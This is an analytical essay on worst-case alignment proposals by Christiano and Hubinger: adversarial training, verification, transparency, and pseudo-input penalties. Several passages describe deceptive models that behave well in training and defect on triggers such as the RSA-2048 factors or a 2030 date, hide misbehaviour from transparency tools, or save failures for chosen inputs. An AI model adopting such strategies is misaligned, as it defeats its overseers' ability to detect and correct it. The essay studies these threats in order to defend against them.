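# Did Narrower Worst-Case Targets Move the Difficulty of Alignment into Transparency and Latent Knowledge?

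## What "never unacceptable" asks for, and three proposed ways to get it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. One very demanding version of this goal is a system that understands what people want so well that it always does what is best. In the second half of the 2010s, some researchers began to work towards the weaker goal of a system that never does anything intolerable, and left it to ordinary training to make the system useful most of the time. This weaker goal is a worst-case target, which has to hold on every input the system could meet, however rare or strange, whereas an average-case target has to hold only on the whole.

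Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued for the weaker goal in a February 2018 blog post and described three techniques that might achieve it. He was hopeful, but wrote that the difficulty of worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with existing methods might prove impossible. Much of the later debate is about whether the weaker goal made the problem smaller or only moved it into the definition of "intolerable", the competence of whoever judges the system, or the ability to see what goes on inside it.

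### Why a good average does not rule out a disaster

Developers build a modern AI model by running it on a large collection of examples, scoring the results, and adjusting the model's internal numbers to raise the score. The standard method for making these adjustments is gradient descent. They then test the model on examples they held back. Google DeepMind (2019), in an article on finding bugs in learned models, described this as the prevailing practice and noted that it measures average performance, not how badly a model can do at worst.

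Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in a million, at random, and its developers test it on 100,000 inputs. They have about a 90% chance of seeing no disasters. If they then release the model and it handles ten million requests, they should expect about ten. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the inputs after release resemble those in the test. Often they don't, because circumstances change and some users look for inputs that break the model.

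*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives some reason to doubt that the gap will close by itself as models improve. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which play far better than any human, were highly vulnerable to deliberate attack, and so were the language models of the time. Board games are a narrow test, and the article concludes only that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* adds a theoretical reason for doubt. It studies systems that first learn from data what to count as success and then optimise for it, and reports that a worst-case safety guarantee is impossible in many, perhaps most, reasonable settings. That might explain why jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) are so hard to prevent,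 although the article itself treats the result as only weak evidence about the state of alignment methods.

This matters little for most software. If a model makes an occasional mistake and someone can repair the damage, developers can add the mistake to the training data and carry on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on this. It proposes training models through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and claims that this might be enough where a few mistakes are tolerable.

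That reasoning fails for catastrophes. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (paulfchristiano, 2019), first published in May 2016, defines a catastrophe as anything so bad that we would not accept it even once. It gives the example of a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and a noted pessimist, Christiano described a worse kind, in which a model encounters something new and fails by dismantling the mechanism that would have corrected it. Retraining can't fix that failure.

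### Acceptable instead of best

The owner of a firm knows that her bookkeeper won't get every entry right, but she can insist that the bookkeeper never steal. Christiano calls this kind of standard acceptability, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which builds on his work, quotes two conditions he placed on it. The standard must be strong enough that we can be content with a model that always meets it and also scores well on average. It must also be weak enough that insisting on it "wouldn't make a hard problem too much harder".

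"Never steal" meets both conditions. An owner has little reason to complain about a bookkeeper who is always honest and is competent on most days, and honesty doesn't make the sums harder. Honest mistakes count as acceptable here, but so does doing nothing all day, so the bookkeeper still needs a good average score as well as acceptable behavior.

It is fairly clear why this looked easier than "always best". Doing what is best means tracing a very complicated boundary exactly, while a system that only has to avoid irreversible harm can stay well back from the edge and be conservative whenever it is unsure. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano split the hope into two claims. The first is that a model can leave a wide margin around catastrophe without becoming much worse at its task. The second is that a training process can distinguish models that leave such a margin from those that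 would fail terribly somewhere. Most of the remaining difficulty is in the second claim.

Yudkowsky doubted that training could produce a model that never behaves unacceptably. He expected gradient descent to produce a function that mostly fits its target but departs from it in odd places, which he called squiggles, and he expected powerful optimisation to run into them. Christiano replied that he was not trying to fit a complicated target exactly. He argued that a large set of models satisfies an easy property on every input, and that training only has to keep improving performance within that set. This is a good reply if the property is easy, but not every property is. The bookkeeper example may mislead here, because theft is a narrow act. Another objection from the same period was that an AI with an ambitious task cannot treat "avoid catastrophe" as a bounded part of the job, since nearly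 everything it reasons about affects whether a catastrophe happens.

Christiano narrowed the target once more by separating two kinds of failure. In a benign failure, a system performs poorly because it doesn't know how to handle an unfamiliar situation, as when a bookkeeper misreads a smudged invoice and pays the wrong sum. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues an end that nobody intended, as when a bookkeeper invents a supplier and pays it amounts just small enough for the auditors to miss. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. Like human incompetence, they can still be very dangerous when the stakes are high, but unlike malign failures, they don't systematically push the world towards some other set of goals. He also thought malign failures were less likely, and possibly avoidable even in the worst case.

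Christiano conceded that the line between the two can blur. A system might predict what a person prefers, then search through all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, that is an honest mistake, but the system then uses its full intelligence to pursue something the person doesn't want. Christiano's remedy was to aim for corrigible systems instead of optimal ones. Corrigible systems, roughly, accept correction and help their operators stay in control. He called the hope that this would sharpen the line "highly speculative". The narrower target therefore already depends on corrigibility. Wei Dai, another alignment researcher, noticed that the dependence is mutual, because without some worst-case guarantee, training could produce a model that looks corrigible on the training examples and does something malign later.

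The word "never" also covers less than it seems to. The 2016 essay assumes that some ways of acting never lead to a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes, then some environment produces a disaster no matter how the system acts. To avoid this, either someone must limit what the environment can do, or the judge must consider whether the system's actions were knowably going to cause harm. Another commenter pointed out that the essay does ask for something like the second option, since a record should count as catastrophic only when the system made a catastrophically bad decision in circumstances that we could fairly expect it to handle. Shah answered that the essay should then have flagged this as a property the judge needs. It is a demanding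 requirement, because the judge has to assess blame as well as damage. Shah thought "robust corrigibility" was a better name for the result than "never letting a catastrophe happen".

### An overseer smarter than the model

In these proposals, the model's outputs are judged by an overseer, who may be a person, a model, or the two working together. Christiano wrote in 2018 that his three techniques were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model in training. He hoped to get such an overseer through amplification, in which a human consults many copies of a model, each working on a piece of a question, so that the combination is more capable than any single copy. The concrete aim is then to find a model that never gives an output the overseer would diagnose as catastrophically bad. He suspected that part of the field's pessimism about reliability came from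 imagining models much smarter than the people who check them.

Much depends on this assumption. *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) allows a human judge only for weak systems, because a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human. For powerful systems, it requires a team of humans and AIs more competent than the system being trained. The 2018 post adds that even a strong overseer may need a solution to informed oversight, the problem of giving the overseer access to what the model knew when it chose its output. Both texts describe what such an overseer would make possible, but neither shows that anyone can build one.

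### Adversarial training

In 2016, Christiano gave a simple solution to the problem that assumes unlimited time. Before the system acts in the world, its developers run it in every possible environment and show each record to the judge. Whenever the judge finds a catastrophe, they add that record to the training data with a reward of −1 (ordinary rewards run from 0 to 1) and start the search again. The process ends if the system is a competent learner, since the number of corrections cannot much exceed the time the system needs to learn the best catastrophe-free way of acting. However, the search through environments is exponentially large.

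Adversarial training replaces that search with a second model, the adversary, which tries to produce situations in which the first model fails. The adversary earns +1 when a catastrophe results and −1 when none does, and developers train the first model on every catastrophe. Once the adversary has failed a fixed number of times in a row, they give the first model a real task. They then have to hope that the adversary's failure means no catastrophe will happen in real situations.

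Christiano's 2018 post explains why that hope is weak. Suppose that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The twentieth failure takes about twelve days to find, the thirtieth 34 years, and the fortieth almost 35,000 years. Doubling the computing power finds only one more failure in the same time. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will contain kinds of failure that the search stopped too early to find. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows why removing failures in testing gives little evidence about how many are left.

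He proposed to make the adversary's job easier, and listed several ways to do it:

- use interpretability, the study of a model's internals, to point the adversary towards likely failures;
- count it as a win for the adversary if the model merely starts to think in a way that could lead to catastrophe under other conditions;
- combine the search with formal verification;
- let the adversary set some of the model's internal computation directly, instead of only its inputs;
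- change the inputs so that the adversary can fake them more easily;
- make the adversary itself smarter through amplification.

Half of these depend on access to the model's internals. The fourth is hard to get right even with access, because an adversary with too much freedom to change the model's internal states can force a catastrophe in any model. The developers need a way to restrict it to states that could arise naturally. Christiano also mentioned that the training might converge slowly or not at all, which he thought was a research problem and probably not a fatal one.

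### Verification

Verification seeks a certificate, which is a proof that no bad input exists. This is a stronger guarantee than adversarial training offers, because adversarial training only searches for bad inputs and can miss them. Christiano named two obstacles. Interesting models are so complex that their properties are extremely hard to prove, and someone has to specify the property first.

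He was not very worried about complexity, because developers can train a model with later verification in mind and need to prove only an "easy" property that the model satisfies by a wide margin. Specification seemed to him at first more like an unfixable problem, because nobody knows how to write "this output is not catastrophic" as a mathematical formula. He proposed three ways around this, but said he found none of them satisfactory alone.

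One proposal is to use the overseer's judgement as the specification. But the overseer is partly a physical person, and a proof needs a mathematical object, so developers would have to train a model of the overseer and prove things relative to that. Christiano admitted that this only shifts the problem to the overseer model, which might be wrong in rare cases. He thought the shift was still useful because the overseer model never has to run in deployment. It can therefore be very slow, and verification could then make a fast model as reliable as the slow one.

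The second proposal is amplification. If developers already trust a model of some process H, and the overseer is an amplified version of H, they can use that model to build a trusted model of the overseer. They then use the overseer model to verify a more capable model, amplify that one, and repeat. How to take the first step remains open, because there is no earlier trusted model to build on. Christiano suggested starting with a narrow range of questions, with weaker models, or with some simple, explicit core of reasoning that involves no human.

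The remaining approach aims to avoid the need for a specification. Let X be the set of inputs a model could receive. A direct proof of safety would show that each member of X is harmless, but a model whose input is only a hundred yes-or-no values has about 10^30 possible inputs. Mathematicians often get a shorter proof by searching a larger set that contains X and has a simpler structure. If the larger set contains no attack, neither does X. In one family of methods, the adversary may offer a "pseudodistribution" instead of a real probability distribution over attacks. A pseudodistribution is an object that passes certain simple tests for being a probability distribution. Allowing these makes the adversary's task easier, but it also shortens the proof that the adversary fails.

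Christiano proposed doing the same with the catastrophe judge, extending it to evaluate these relaxed attacks as well as ordinary inputs, and then training an adversary against it. He noted that the result would have "a subtle statistical interpretation" and would no longer be a certificate in the traditional sense. This guarantee would be considerably weaker than a proof. The judge's task would also be harder, because it would have to evaluate attacks that correspond to no real situation.

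### Transparency

The third technique is to examine the model's internal reasoning during training. Christiano illustrated the need for it with aliens who breed humans to solve maths problems. After a few generations of selection, every surviving human solves whatever problem the aliens set. The aliens might conclude from behaviour alone that humans solve problems faithfully under all conditions. If they could read the humans' minds, they might learn that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop at the first chance of escape.

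Christiano argued that malign failures in particular should be visible. A model trained by gradient descent becomes intelligent only through its performance on the training examples, so a part of the model that never does anything during training cannot become intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use machinery that was already running in training, together with something that checks for the conditions under which to behave differently. If so, overseers can study the model at work on real training data instead of analysing it in the abstract. This approach doesn't work for benign failures, because a model can be incompetent in a new situation without any machinery having been at work beforehand. Christiano warned that the whole discussion was extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

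Christiano also conceded two larger difficulties. First, understanding what a model thinks probably requires being much smarter than the model, so transparency depends on amplification keeping the overseers ahead. Second, when developers discover a failure, the natural response is to construct examples of it and train the model on them, but doing this repeatedly may remove only the failures that their tools can read. He advised anyone with shaky confidence in their methods who finds one potential catastrophe to treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

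A more pessimistic argument of the time was about a hypothetical model that spends 99% of its thinking on doing what a corrigible system would do, and 1% on working out whether and how to turn against its operators. There are many ways to hide the 1%, so the overseers would need to understand the model completely. Christiano's argument implies that the 1% is detectable in principle, but it doesn't settle how completely the overseers would have to understand the model.

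### Shah's objections and Christiano's replies

Shah also commented on the 2018 post. He supported the research and agreed that each technique removes some failures, but he saw no strong argument that any of them would deliver good worst-case performance. He allowed that an adversary with enough additional information might find every failure, but thought it would be "very hard to knowably meet this standard", because a single overlooked route to catastrophe is enough to fail it. He thought the lack of a specification ruled out verification unless other methods made up for it. Using verification only to pass guarantees from one model to the next seemed possible to him in theory but very resource-intensive in practice, since most verification techniques assume unlimited fast access to the specification, which here is an overseer that is slow and takes many resources to consult. He thought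 transparency would add safety but not guarantee it, because nobody can promise that the tools will show all possible failures in a form that people understand.

Christiano replied that a specification somewhat slower than the model should only make verification take somewhat more computation. Shah was worried about the number of queries, because a worst-case guarantee might take orders of magnitude more of them than training does, and the ratio would worsen as the environment grew more complex. Christiano doubted that this holds in general. He argued that verification might add little computation if the task is hard enough to use nearly all of the model's capacity and the property is easy, in the sense that a random model has it or every model has a close neighbour with it. Shah agreed that the amount of computation was not a clear obstruction. Their agreement depended on acceptability being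 easy to satisfy, which was still a hope, and nobody had yet defined acceptability.

Shah had also misunderstood the transparency argument as assuming that AI systems will not generalise well beyond their training data. Christiano said he was claiming only that the parts of a model that exhibit intelligence must do something on the training data, because performance there is the only thing that made them intelligent. Shah accepted this.

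Christiano's replies in the thread don't answer the rest of the objections. He doesn't claim, there or in his post, that developers could know they had found every failure or that transparency tools would reveal all of them. He concluded in the post that the techniques complement one another and that he had not run into a convincing deal-breaker. Shah wanted a positive reason for optimism, and he seems to have been right that the post doesn't contain one.

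### The revised version

A reader of the republished post pointed out that Christiano had already written an updated version, "Worst-case guarantees". The 2018 text doesn't use the word "acceptable" or state the two conditions that *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes from him, so the revision most likely introduced them. It probably also introduced the pseudo-input, a description the adversary may provide in place of a situation it cannot produce. This lets the adversary describe dangerous inputs that are impossible to construct during training, such as future events that nobody can predict in full detail.

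If this reading is right, the revision took the idea of an easier search from the mathematics of verification and made it part of adversarial training. The adversary's job became easier and the overseer's harder, because the overseer must now work out what a model would do on an input that nobody can show the model. The two conditions describe what a good definition of "unacceptable" would achieve, but they don't supply one.

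Later work describes much the same problem. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the fundamental difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes", meaning that AI systems must reject catastrophic options even though nobody can safely test whether they will. The essay lists evaluation accuracy and the opacity of AI cognition among the problems that make this harder. A proposal for a worst-case target may reduce these difficulties or implicitly assume them away. To tell which, one has to ask what someone must specify before training or checking can begin, what the overseer must know to recognise a violation, and what must be visible inside the model to rule out a violation that no test has produced.

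## How the search for bad inputs became a transparency problem

A pseudo-input lets the adversary describe a situation that it cannot produce, but someone still has to judge what the model would do in that situation. Evan Hubinger worked on this problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which he wrote at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. He turned the idea of pseudo-inputs into a penalty that developers could in principle train against. Most of the conditions he identified for the penalty to work involved transparency.

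Developers could include acceptability in the score they train the model on. Hubinger expects any safe system to involve something like this, but he doubts it is enough, because it gives only an average-case guarantee. A model that plans ahead may also learn a goal that happened to coincide with a high score during training. In a new situation, the model may still plan well but pursue that goal in ways nobody intended.

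The most worrying possibility is a deceptive model, which behaves well in training because it expects to be tested. *Deceptive Alignment*, which Hubinger builds on here, lists three conditions: the model must have a goal that reaches beyond its next update, understand that training is selecting it for some objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce such a model. A deceptive model matters a great deal for a worst-case target because it is looking for situations that the testers cannot reproduce.

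### Inputs that nobody can produce in training

Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes from a public factoring challenge. A computer can check proposed factors almost instantly, but nobody has publicly found the right ones. An adversary could therefore understand the model perfectly and still be unable to produce an input that makes it misbehave. The model would pass every test and then misbehave years later, when someone publishes the factors.

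In practice, finding the factors of a large number is much harder than checking them. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that the engineer Eric Lu posted a factor of RSA-260, a challenge number much smaller than RSA-2048, in September 2026. Anyone could confirm it with a single division. The previous record, from 2020, had taken months and tens of thousands of computers. According to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*, the largest publicly verified factorisation is now of an 896-bit number, and rumours in November 2026 that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048 came without public proof. Even if RSA-2048 were broken, only this example would stop working, because a deceptive model could wait for something else.

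The trigger can be any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. Hubinger suggests the date. A model trained on web text might wait until its input shows that the year is 2030. Developers can type a false date, but they can't write all the news and documents that a real input from 2030 would refer to. He also suggests a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An adversary that only has to prove that a bad input exists can succeed with RSA-2048, because its factors certainly exist, but fails with the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knows whether a proof exists.

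Christiano suggested letting the adversary set some of the model's internal computation. If the rule "misbehave if the factors appear" sat in one identifiable place, the adversary could turn it into "misbehave". But a model could spread the rule across its network in an obscure form, and telling whether two circuits do the same thing generally takes a lot of computation.

A pseudo-input is a description of an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The adversary writes the description, and the overseer works out from the model's internals what the model would do on such an input. Christiano wanted it to be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the model misbehaves, if any exist. These requirements conflict because broader descriptions make the adversary's search easier, but some are so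 broad that no model could behave acceptably on them, such as Hubinger's example of "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". Christiano's version therefore needed a rule about which descriptions count.

### The penalty

Hubinger first wrote down Christiano's proposal. Let M be the model and Amp(M) its amplified version, which in the simplest case is a human who can consult M. The adversary, Adv(M), is Amp(M) answering which pseudo-input M is most likely to handle unacceptably. The checker, C, is Amp(M) answering whether M is unacceptable on that pseudo-input, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The penalty on M is the checker's answer, C(M, Adv(M)).

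A yes-or-no penalty treats a far-fetched situation just like a common one, and it works only if someone has excluded the impossible descriptions beforehand. Hubinger replaced it with a probability. Let α be a pseudo-input, understood as a statement that is true or false of any given input x, and write "x ~ deploy" for an input that the model receives in deployment. Then:

P(C(M, x) | x ~ deploy) ≈ max over α of P(α(x) | x ~ deploy) × P(C(M, x) | α(x), x ~ deploy)

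The chance that the model behaves unacceptably is roughly the chance that a situation arises times the chance that the model misbehaves in that situation, using the situation that makes this product largest. This removes the need to exclude absurd descriptions of situations, because they are so unlikely to come true that their product is tiny.

The true probabilities are unknown, so Amp(M) has to estimate them. Hubinger writes P_M for these estimates, and the penalty becomes:

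L = P_M(Adv(M)(x) | x ~ deploy) × P_M(C(M, x) | Adv(M)(x), x ~ deploy)

Some of the questions are about mathematical facts, for which ordinary probabilities are not well defined. He suggests asking instead how much Amp(M) would pay for a contract that yields $1 if A and B are both true and gives a full refund if B is false.

Suppose a firm uses a model to pay its bills, and the adversary is considering three situations. The numbers are invented.

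| Situation (α) | Chance that a request fits it | Chance of misbehaviour if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice from a new supplier | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in a million |
| A message that the auditors have switched off their logs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 50 in a million |
| A request containing the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.1 in a million |

The adversary should choose the missing logs, which gives a penalty of 50 in a million. If the three situations never overlap and the model misbehaves nowhere else, the true figure is 52.1 in a million, so the approximation is good. The penalty can never be too high, because the failures in one situation are only part of all failures, but it can be much too low. If the model had a thousand separate weaknesses, each contributing one in a million, the true figure would be one in a thousand, but the penalty would be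 only one in a million.

The adversary can avoid this by describing all thousand weaknesses at once. Hubinger thought the approximation was exact only if some pseudo-input matched the model's failures precisely. A reader pointed out that it is also exact for a description that fits every input, since the first factor is then 1 and the second is the overall chance of failure. That is correct, but such a description doesn't help the overseer, who still has to work out how likely the model is to misbehave.

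The table also shows how small a probability the overseer has to estimate. If the firm sends the model 100 million requests, the RSA trigger leads to about ten failures, even though it adds almost nothing to the penalty. To keep the chance of any failure near 1%, the developers would need a failure rate of about one in ten billion per request, and an overseer whose estimates are reliable at that level. Hubinger also gives a formula for a whole set of deployment inputs, which uses the probability that the situation comes up at all. That probability is less extreme, but to estimate it the overseer has to forecast the entire deployment.

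### How much a clean record proves

Some unacceptable models have no trigger and occasionally fail at random. Hubinger calculates how well ordinary testing can guard against them. The calculation assumes that the model behaves acceptably with probability p at each step, that the steps are independent, and that p is the same in training and deployment. It also assumes that, before any evidence, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

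After n clean training steps, high values of p have become more plausible. The probability density for p is now (n + 1)pⁿ. For a given p, the chance that the next m steps in deployment are all clean is pᵐ. Averaging this over the possible values of p gives:

∫₀¹ (n + 1) pⁿ pᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one failure in deployment is one minus this, or m/(n + m + 1).

After a million clean training steps, the chance of at least one failure is 10,000/1,010,001, or about 1%, over 10,000 steps of deployment, and 1,000,000/2,000,001, or almost exactly one half, over a million. Testing gives good protection only if it is much longer than the deployment. A firm that expects ten million requests and wants a 99% chance of no failure would need about 990 million clean tests.

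Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative because it treats a model that fails half the time as no less likely than one that almost never fails, while developers usually know it is less likely. He also considers deployments that can survive a few failures. Let ε be the chance of at least one failure over m deployment steps. If a disaster takes d failures, its chance falls to roughly εᵈ, and if those failures must be consecutive, to roughly εᵈ/mᵈ⁻¹. In the example with 10,000 deployment steps, a 1% risk becomes about 1 in 10,000 if a disaster takes two failures, and about 1 in 100 million if it takes two in a row. He fitted these formulas to numerical experiments and describes them as highly approximate. They don't help when even one failure is unacceptable.

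This reasoning assumes independence, which a deceptive model breaks. A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well until it recognises that it is in deployment are both certain to produce a million clean training steps, so those steps are no evidence for one over the other. The formula gives 1% for both, but the true figure for the deceptive model may be close to 100%.

If developers could make training and deployment indistinguishable, a deceptive model's best plan would be to misbehave at random, rarely enough to survive training but often enough to succeed at least once in deployment. Hubinger finds that the chance of failure is then m/(n + m), nearly the same as before, so the bound would hold against a deceptive model as well. It might not hold if the model cared more about some inputs than others and saved its misbehaviour for those, which may be the inputs where it does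 most harm.

He suggests two ways to get to that position. Developers could use the model only on inputs that it considers likely in training, or they could train it to forget whatever it knows about the difference. Either way, they need to know what the model believes about its situation, which already requires transparency.

### Models with no trigger to find

A deceptive model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 has a plan that someone might read, but Hubinger describes other models that are harder to assess.

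In what he calls suboptimality alignment, a model behaves well only because it has not thought things through. A bookkeeper, for example, might never have stolen only because she has not noticed that nobody checks the petty cash. Even a perfect reading of her mind today would find no plan to steal. A model might likewise become deceptive when it has more time to think or learns something new about its circumstances. The overseer has to establish that the model would stay acceptable in every situation it could meet, and other AI systems might deliberately look for one in which it would not.

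This case challenges Christiano's argument that malign failures should be visible during training, because the model uses its ordinary reasoning and may not run a separate, detectable check for whether the right moment has come.

Other models learn while they run. Their goals may be fine, but the strategies they learn may not be, and a guarantee about the original training provides little assurance about this later learning. A deceptive model could also bias this learning towards strategies that serve its own ends.

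A model may also contain its own prediction of what the overseer would find unacceptable. It might use this prediction to behave well, or to find out what it can get away with. Hubinger thinks it would help to give the overseer the model's training history, so that the overseer can see how the prediction developed and whether the model constructed it to deceive.

### A model that oversees itself

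Amp(M) supplies the adversary, the checker and the probability estimates, and it is built from M, the model being checked. Hubinger separates the recursion problem, which is how to stop Amp(M) from behaving unacceptably if M does, from the oversight problem, which is how an acceptable Amp(M) could make an unacceptable M acceptable.

He has a partial answer to the recursion problem. The method only has to work for the models that training passes through, not for every conceivable model. Developers could keep an older version of the model that they trust and let its amplified form inspect the newer ones. Suppose a new version needs at least 1,000 training steps before it could fool the old one. Just before that limit, the old version searches the intermediate models for the point where something unacceptable first appeared, and the developers retrain from just before it. If the problem persists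 once it has appeared, the search can halve the range with each inspection, so about ten inspections are enough.

This would take little effort, but developers would have to know the limit. Hubinger doesn't say how to measure it, and an overseer that has already been fooled cannot report that the limit has been exceeded. He expects the limit to depend on how good the oversight is, so solving the recursion problem largely requires solving the oversight problem first.

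He also considers making the adversary a separate system, perhaps a theorem prover that knows too little about the world to learn complex deception. Someone would still have to show that this system is acceptable, but that might be easier. Another option is to train several models and act only when they all agree, so that one good model is enough. If each of five models had an independent 20% chance of being good, at least one would be good about two times in three. But models trained in similar ways are unlikely to be independent, so the actual odds could be much worse.

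### Four conditions for success

For the oversight problem, Hubinger's post sets out four conditions. Let ε be the highest probability of unacceptable behaviour that the developers will tolerate.

1. If P_M puts the probability of unacceptable behaviour below ε, it really is below ε.
2. If a bad model's true probability is above ε, some pseudo-input exists that will convince P_M of this.
3. The adversary can find such a pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
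4. There is a good model that is not too hard to find, and P_M is confident that its probability is below ε.

Reliable estimates require a clear definition of unacceptable behaviour. Hubinger assumes that the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is clear enough for a model to learn, so he doesn't go further than Christiano in defining it. One commenter doubted that people could draw such a line before deployment, because they would have to judge future worlds that they couldn't understand even with powerful help. He suggested that acceptable behaviour should include responding properly to continuing feedback, so that people wouldn't have to settle everything in advance.

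The overseer also needs a good picture of deployment. Hubinger notes that this could backfire, because Amp(M) draws on M's knowledge, and a model that understands how deployment differs from training is better at choosing when to misbehave. Training also changes what deployment looks like. If the adversary names a dangerous situation and developers train the problem away, the situation may become less likely, which gives the adversary less reason to name it. The commenter who raised this was unsure how much it mattered, but suggested avoiding the circularity by asking what would happen if training stopped and deployment began now.

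Estimates are even harder to make for situations that nobody can produce, because the overseer has no examples to learn from. Hubinger offers a reason for hope. If M cannot recognise a condition, the condition shouldn't affect M's behaviour, so the overseer can ignore it. If M can recognise it, Amp(M) should know about it too, because Amp(M) has access to everything M knows. The second step is doubtful because someone who can question a model doesn't automatically learn everything it knows, especially if the model withholds some of it.

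The two conditions about bad models look easier, because Hubinger wants the overseer to be uncertain by default. A bad model then passes only if the overseer becomes convinced that it is safe, and the adversary only has to show that failure is a real possibility. For an opaque model, the adversary can do this by naming a way it could fail that its visible parts don't rule out.

But an overseer who answers "50%" about every model would trivially meet the first three conditions. This overseer never declares a bad model safe, and the adversary has no trouble raising doubts, but the overseer also never approves a good model. Only the last condition, which Hubinger considers the most critical, rules out such an overseer. It requires that a good model exist, that training be able to find it, and that the model be able to prove it is good. A good model should want to make itself transparent, which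 would help, but it may not be able to.

### Where the difficulty went

In Christiano's version, the "most fundamental obstruction" was implementing a good adversary. Hubinger writes of his own version that "much of the difficulty has been transferred from the adversary to the probability model", P_M. Either the adversary's pseudo-input contains a great deal of useful information, or P_M must find that information by itself. The adversary could simply answer "an input such that M is unacceptable", which would leave P_M with the task of finding all of it.

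Hubinger sees two reasons to keep the adversary rather than ask P_M directly how likely the model is to misbehave. Developers can require the adversary to present its case in a form that P_M can check easily, and they can train it separately, rewarding it for finding the pseudo-inputs that P_M judges most dangerous. Both are useful improvements in how the search is organised, but the overseer still can't learn from them what the model would do in a situation that nobody can show the model.

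The overseer has to look inside the model to do this, so Hubinger calls transparency the core problem. If a good model can make itself transparent enough for Amp(M) to verify, without becoming much harder to find or much worse at its task, he expects the proposal to mostly work, "with a few caveats". If that isn't possible, he thinks the proposal is unlikely to work. He concludes that Amp(M) must know more about M than M does, a standard he takes from Christiano's ascription universality.

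He distinguishes three ways of making a model transparent. Developers can inspect it after training, reward it during training for being easy to understand, or choose an architecture that is easier to understand from the start. He expects to need a combination of these. Whatever the method, he would like it to provide:

- access to the model's picture of the world, including facts it uses but does not state in its output;
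- knowledge of which factors most affect its decisions, so that the overseer notices if good behaviour depends on a single condition;
- an understanding of what it would do in situations that nobody can produce, such as the appearance of the RSA-2048 factors;
- access to its objective, if it is searching for ways to achieve one.

The item about situations nobody can produce is close to the original problem. An overseer who knew broadly what the model would do on every input, including those that no test can contain, would have little need for an adversary or a penalty. Hubinger openly presents the scheme partly as a way to find out what transparency research has to deliver, and he hopes to find the weakest kind of transparency that would be enough. This seems to me a fair use of the formula as a research agenda, but it makes the formula a much smaller part of the solution than it first appears.

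### Can anyone take the model apart?

Hubinger sketches two ways that full transparency might work. In one, developers build the model from separate parts: a picture of the world, a procedure for searching through plans, and an objective. They inspect each part to confirm that nothing has leaked into the others. The overseer then has to check the objective itself, but only needs to confirm that the other parts don't favour any particular set of values.

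Shah guessed that many ways of thinking intelligently don't divide easily into a world model, a search and an objective. He had no objection to studying such a system for insight, but worried about proposing it as a plan. Someone replied that the division was a minor part of the post. Shah agreed, though he noted that it made up much of the part that offered solutions. He withdrew the opinion from his newsletter because he couldn't say clearly what bothered him. His doubt still counts against one of the few concrete suggestions for achieving transparency, though not against the general demand for it.

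The other sketch avoids the objective by training a model that only predicts. A human would study its picture of the world and make the decisions. Hubinger himself worried that this might be too slow to compete with other systems. A commenter doubted that pure prediction is possible at a high level. To predict Apple's share price on the day of a product launch, a very good model might have to work out whether the engineers had solved some technical problem. It might do that by searching for a solution itself, even though it was supposed to do no search.

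### Proposing and checking

Another commenter noticed that the adversary and the model have unequal tasks. Finding a solution is usually much harder than checking one. The adversary has to find a dangerous situation in advance, while the model only has to react when it arises, and may not have predicted that it would react badly.

A model whose plan is to wait for the factors of RSA-2048 must already represent that condition somewhere, so an adversary with good enough transparency tools can read the condition from the model instead of inventing it. But this doesn't help with a model like the bookkeeper who has never noticed the petty cash. The adversary would have to discover the temptation before she does, and then predict how she would respond. The commenter asked whether suboptimality alignment covers all such cases and how serious they are for the scheme, but nobody in the thread answered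 either question.

### Is it too late to inspect a finished model?

Later in 2019, a critic argued that transparency tools could make deception harder to catch. A tool gives an overseer a description of a model, which must be much shorter than the model to be useful, so the tool has to leave things out. A deceptive model that understands the tool can hide its deception in what the tool omits.

The critic's example is an image classifier that recognises cars and has a separate branch for dark images. The branch looks like an ordinary adjustment for lighting, so the tool leaves it out of the description. But the model has learned that it will be deployed at night, and it has put its harmful behaviour in that branch. An overseer as intelligent as the model may still miss the danger, because the description omits the relevant fact. A tool that could identify the branch's significance could report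 that the model is deceptive, leaving the overseer nothing to do. The critic preferred to train a detector directly on the whole model.

Hubinger agreed that there is little hope once a model is trying to fool the transparency tools. He wrote that if someone can hand you an arbitrary model and ask whether it is deceptive, "you've already lost". He wanted to use the tools throughout training to keep the model from reaching that stage. This matters more if a deceptive model can influence its own training, because an inspection at the end might find no trace of how it did so.

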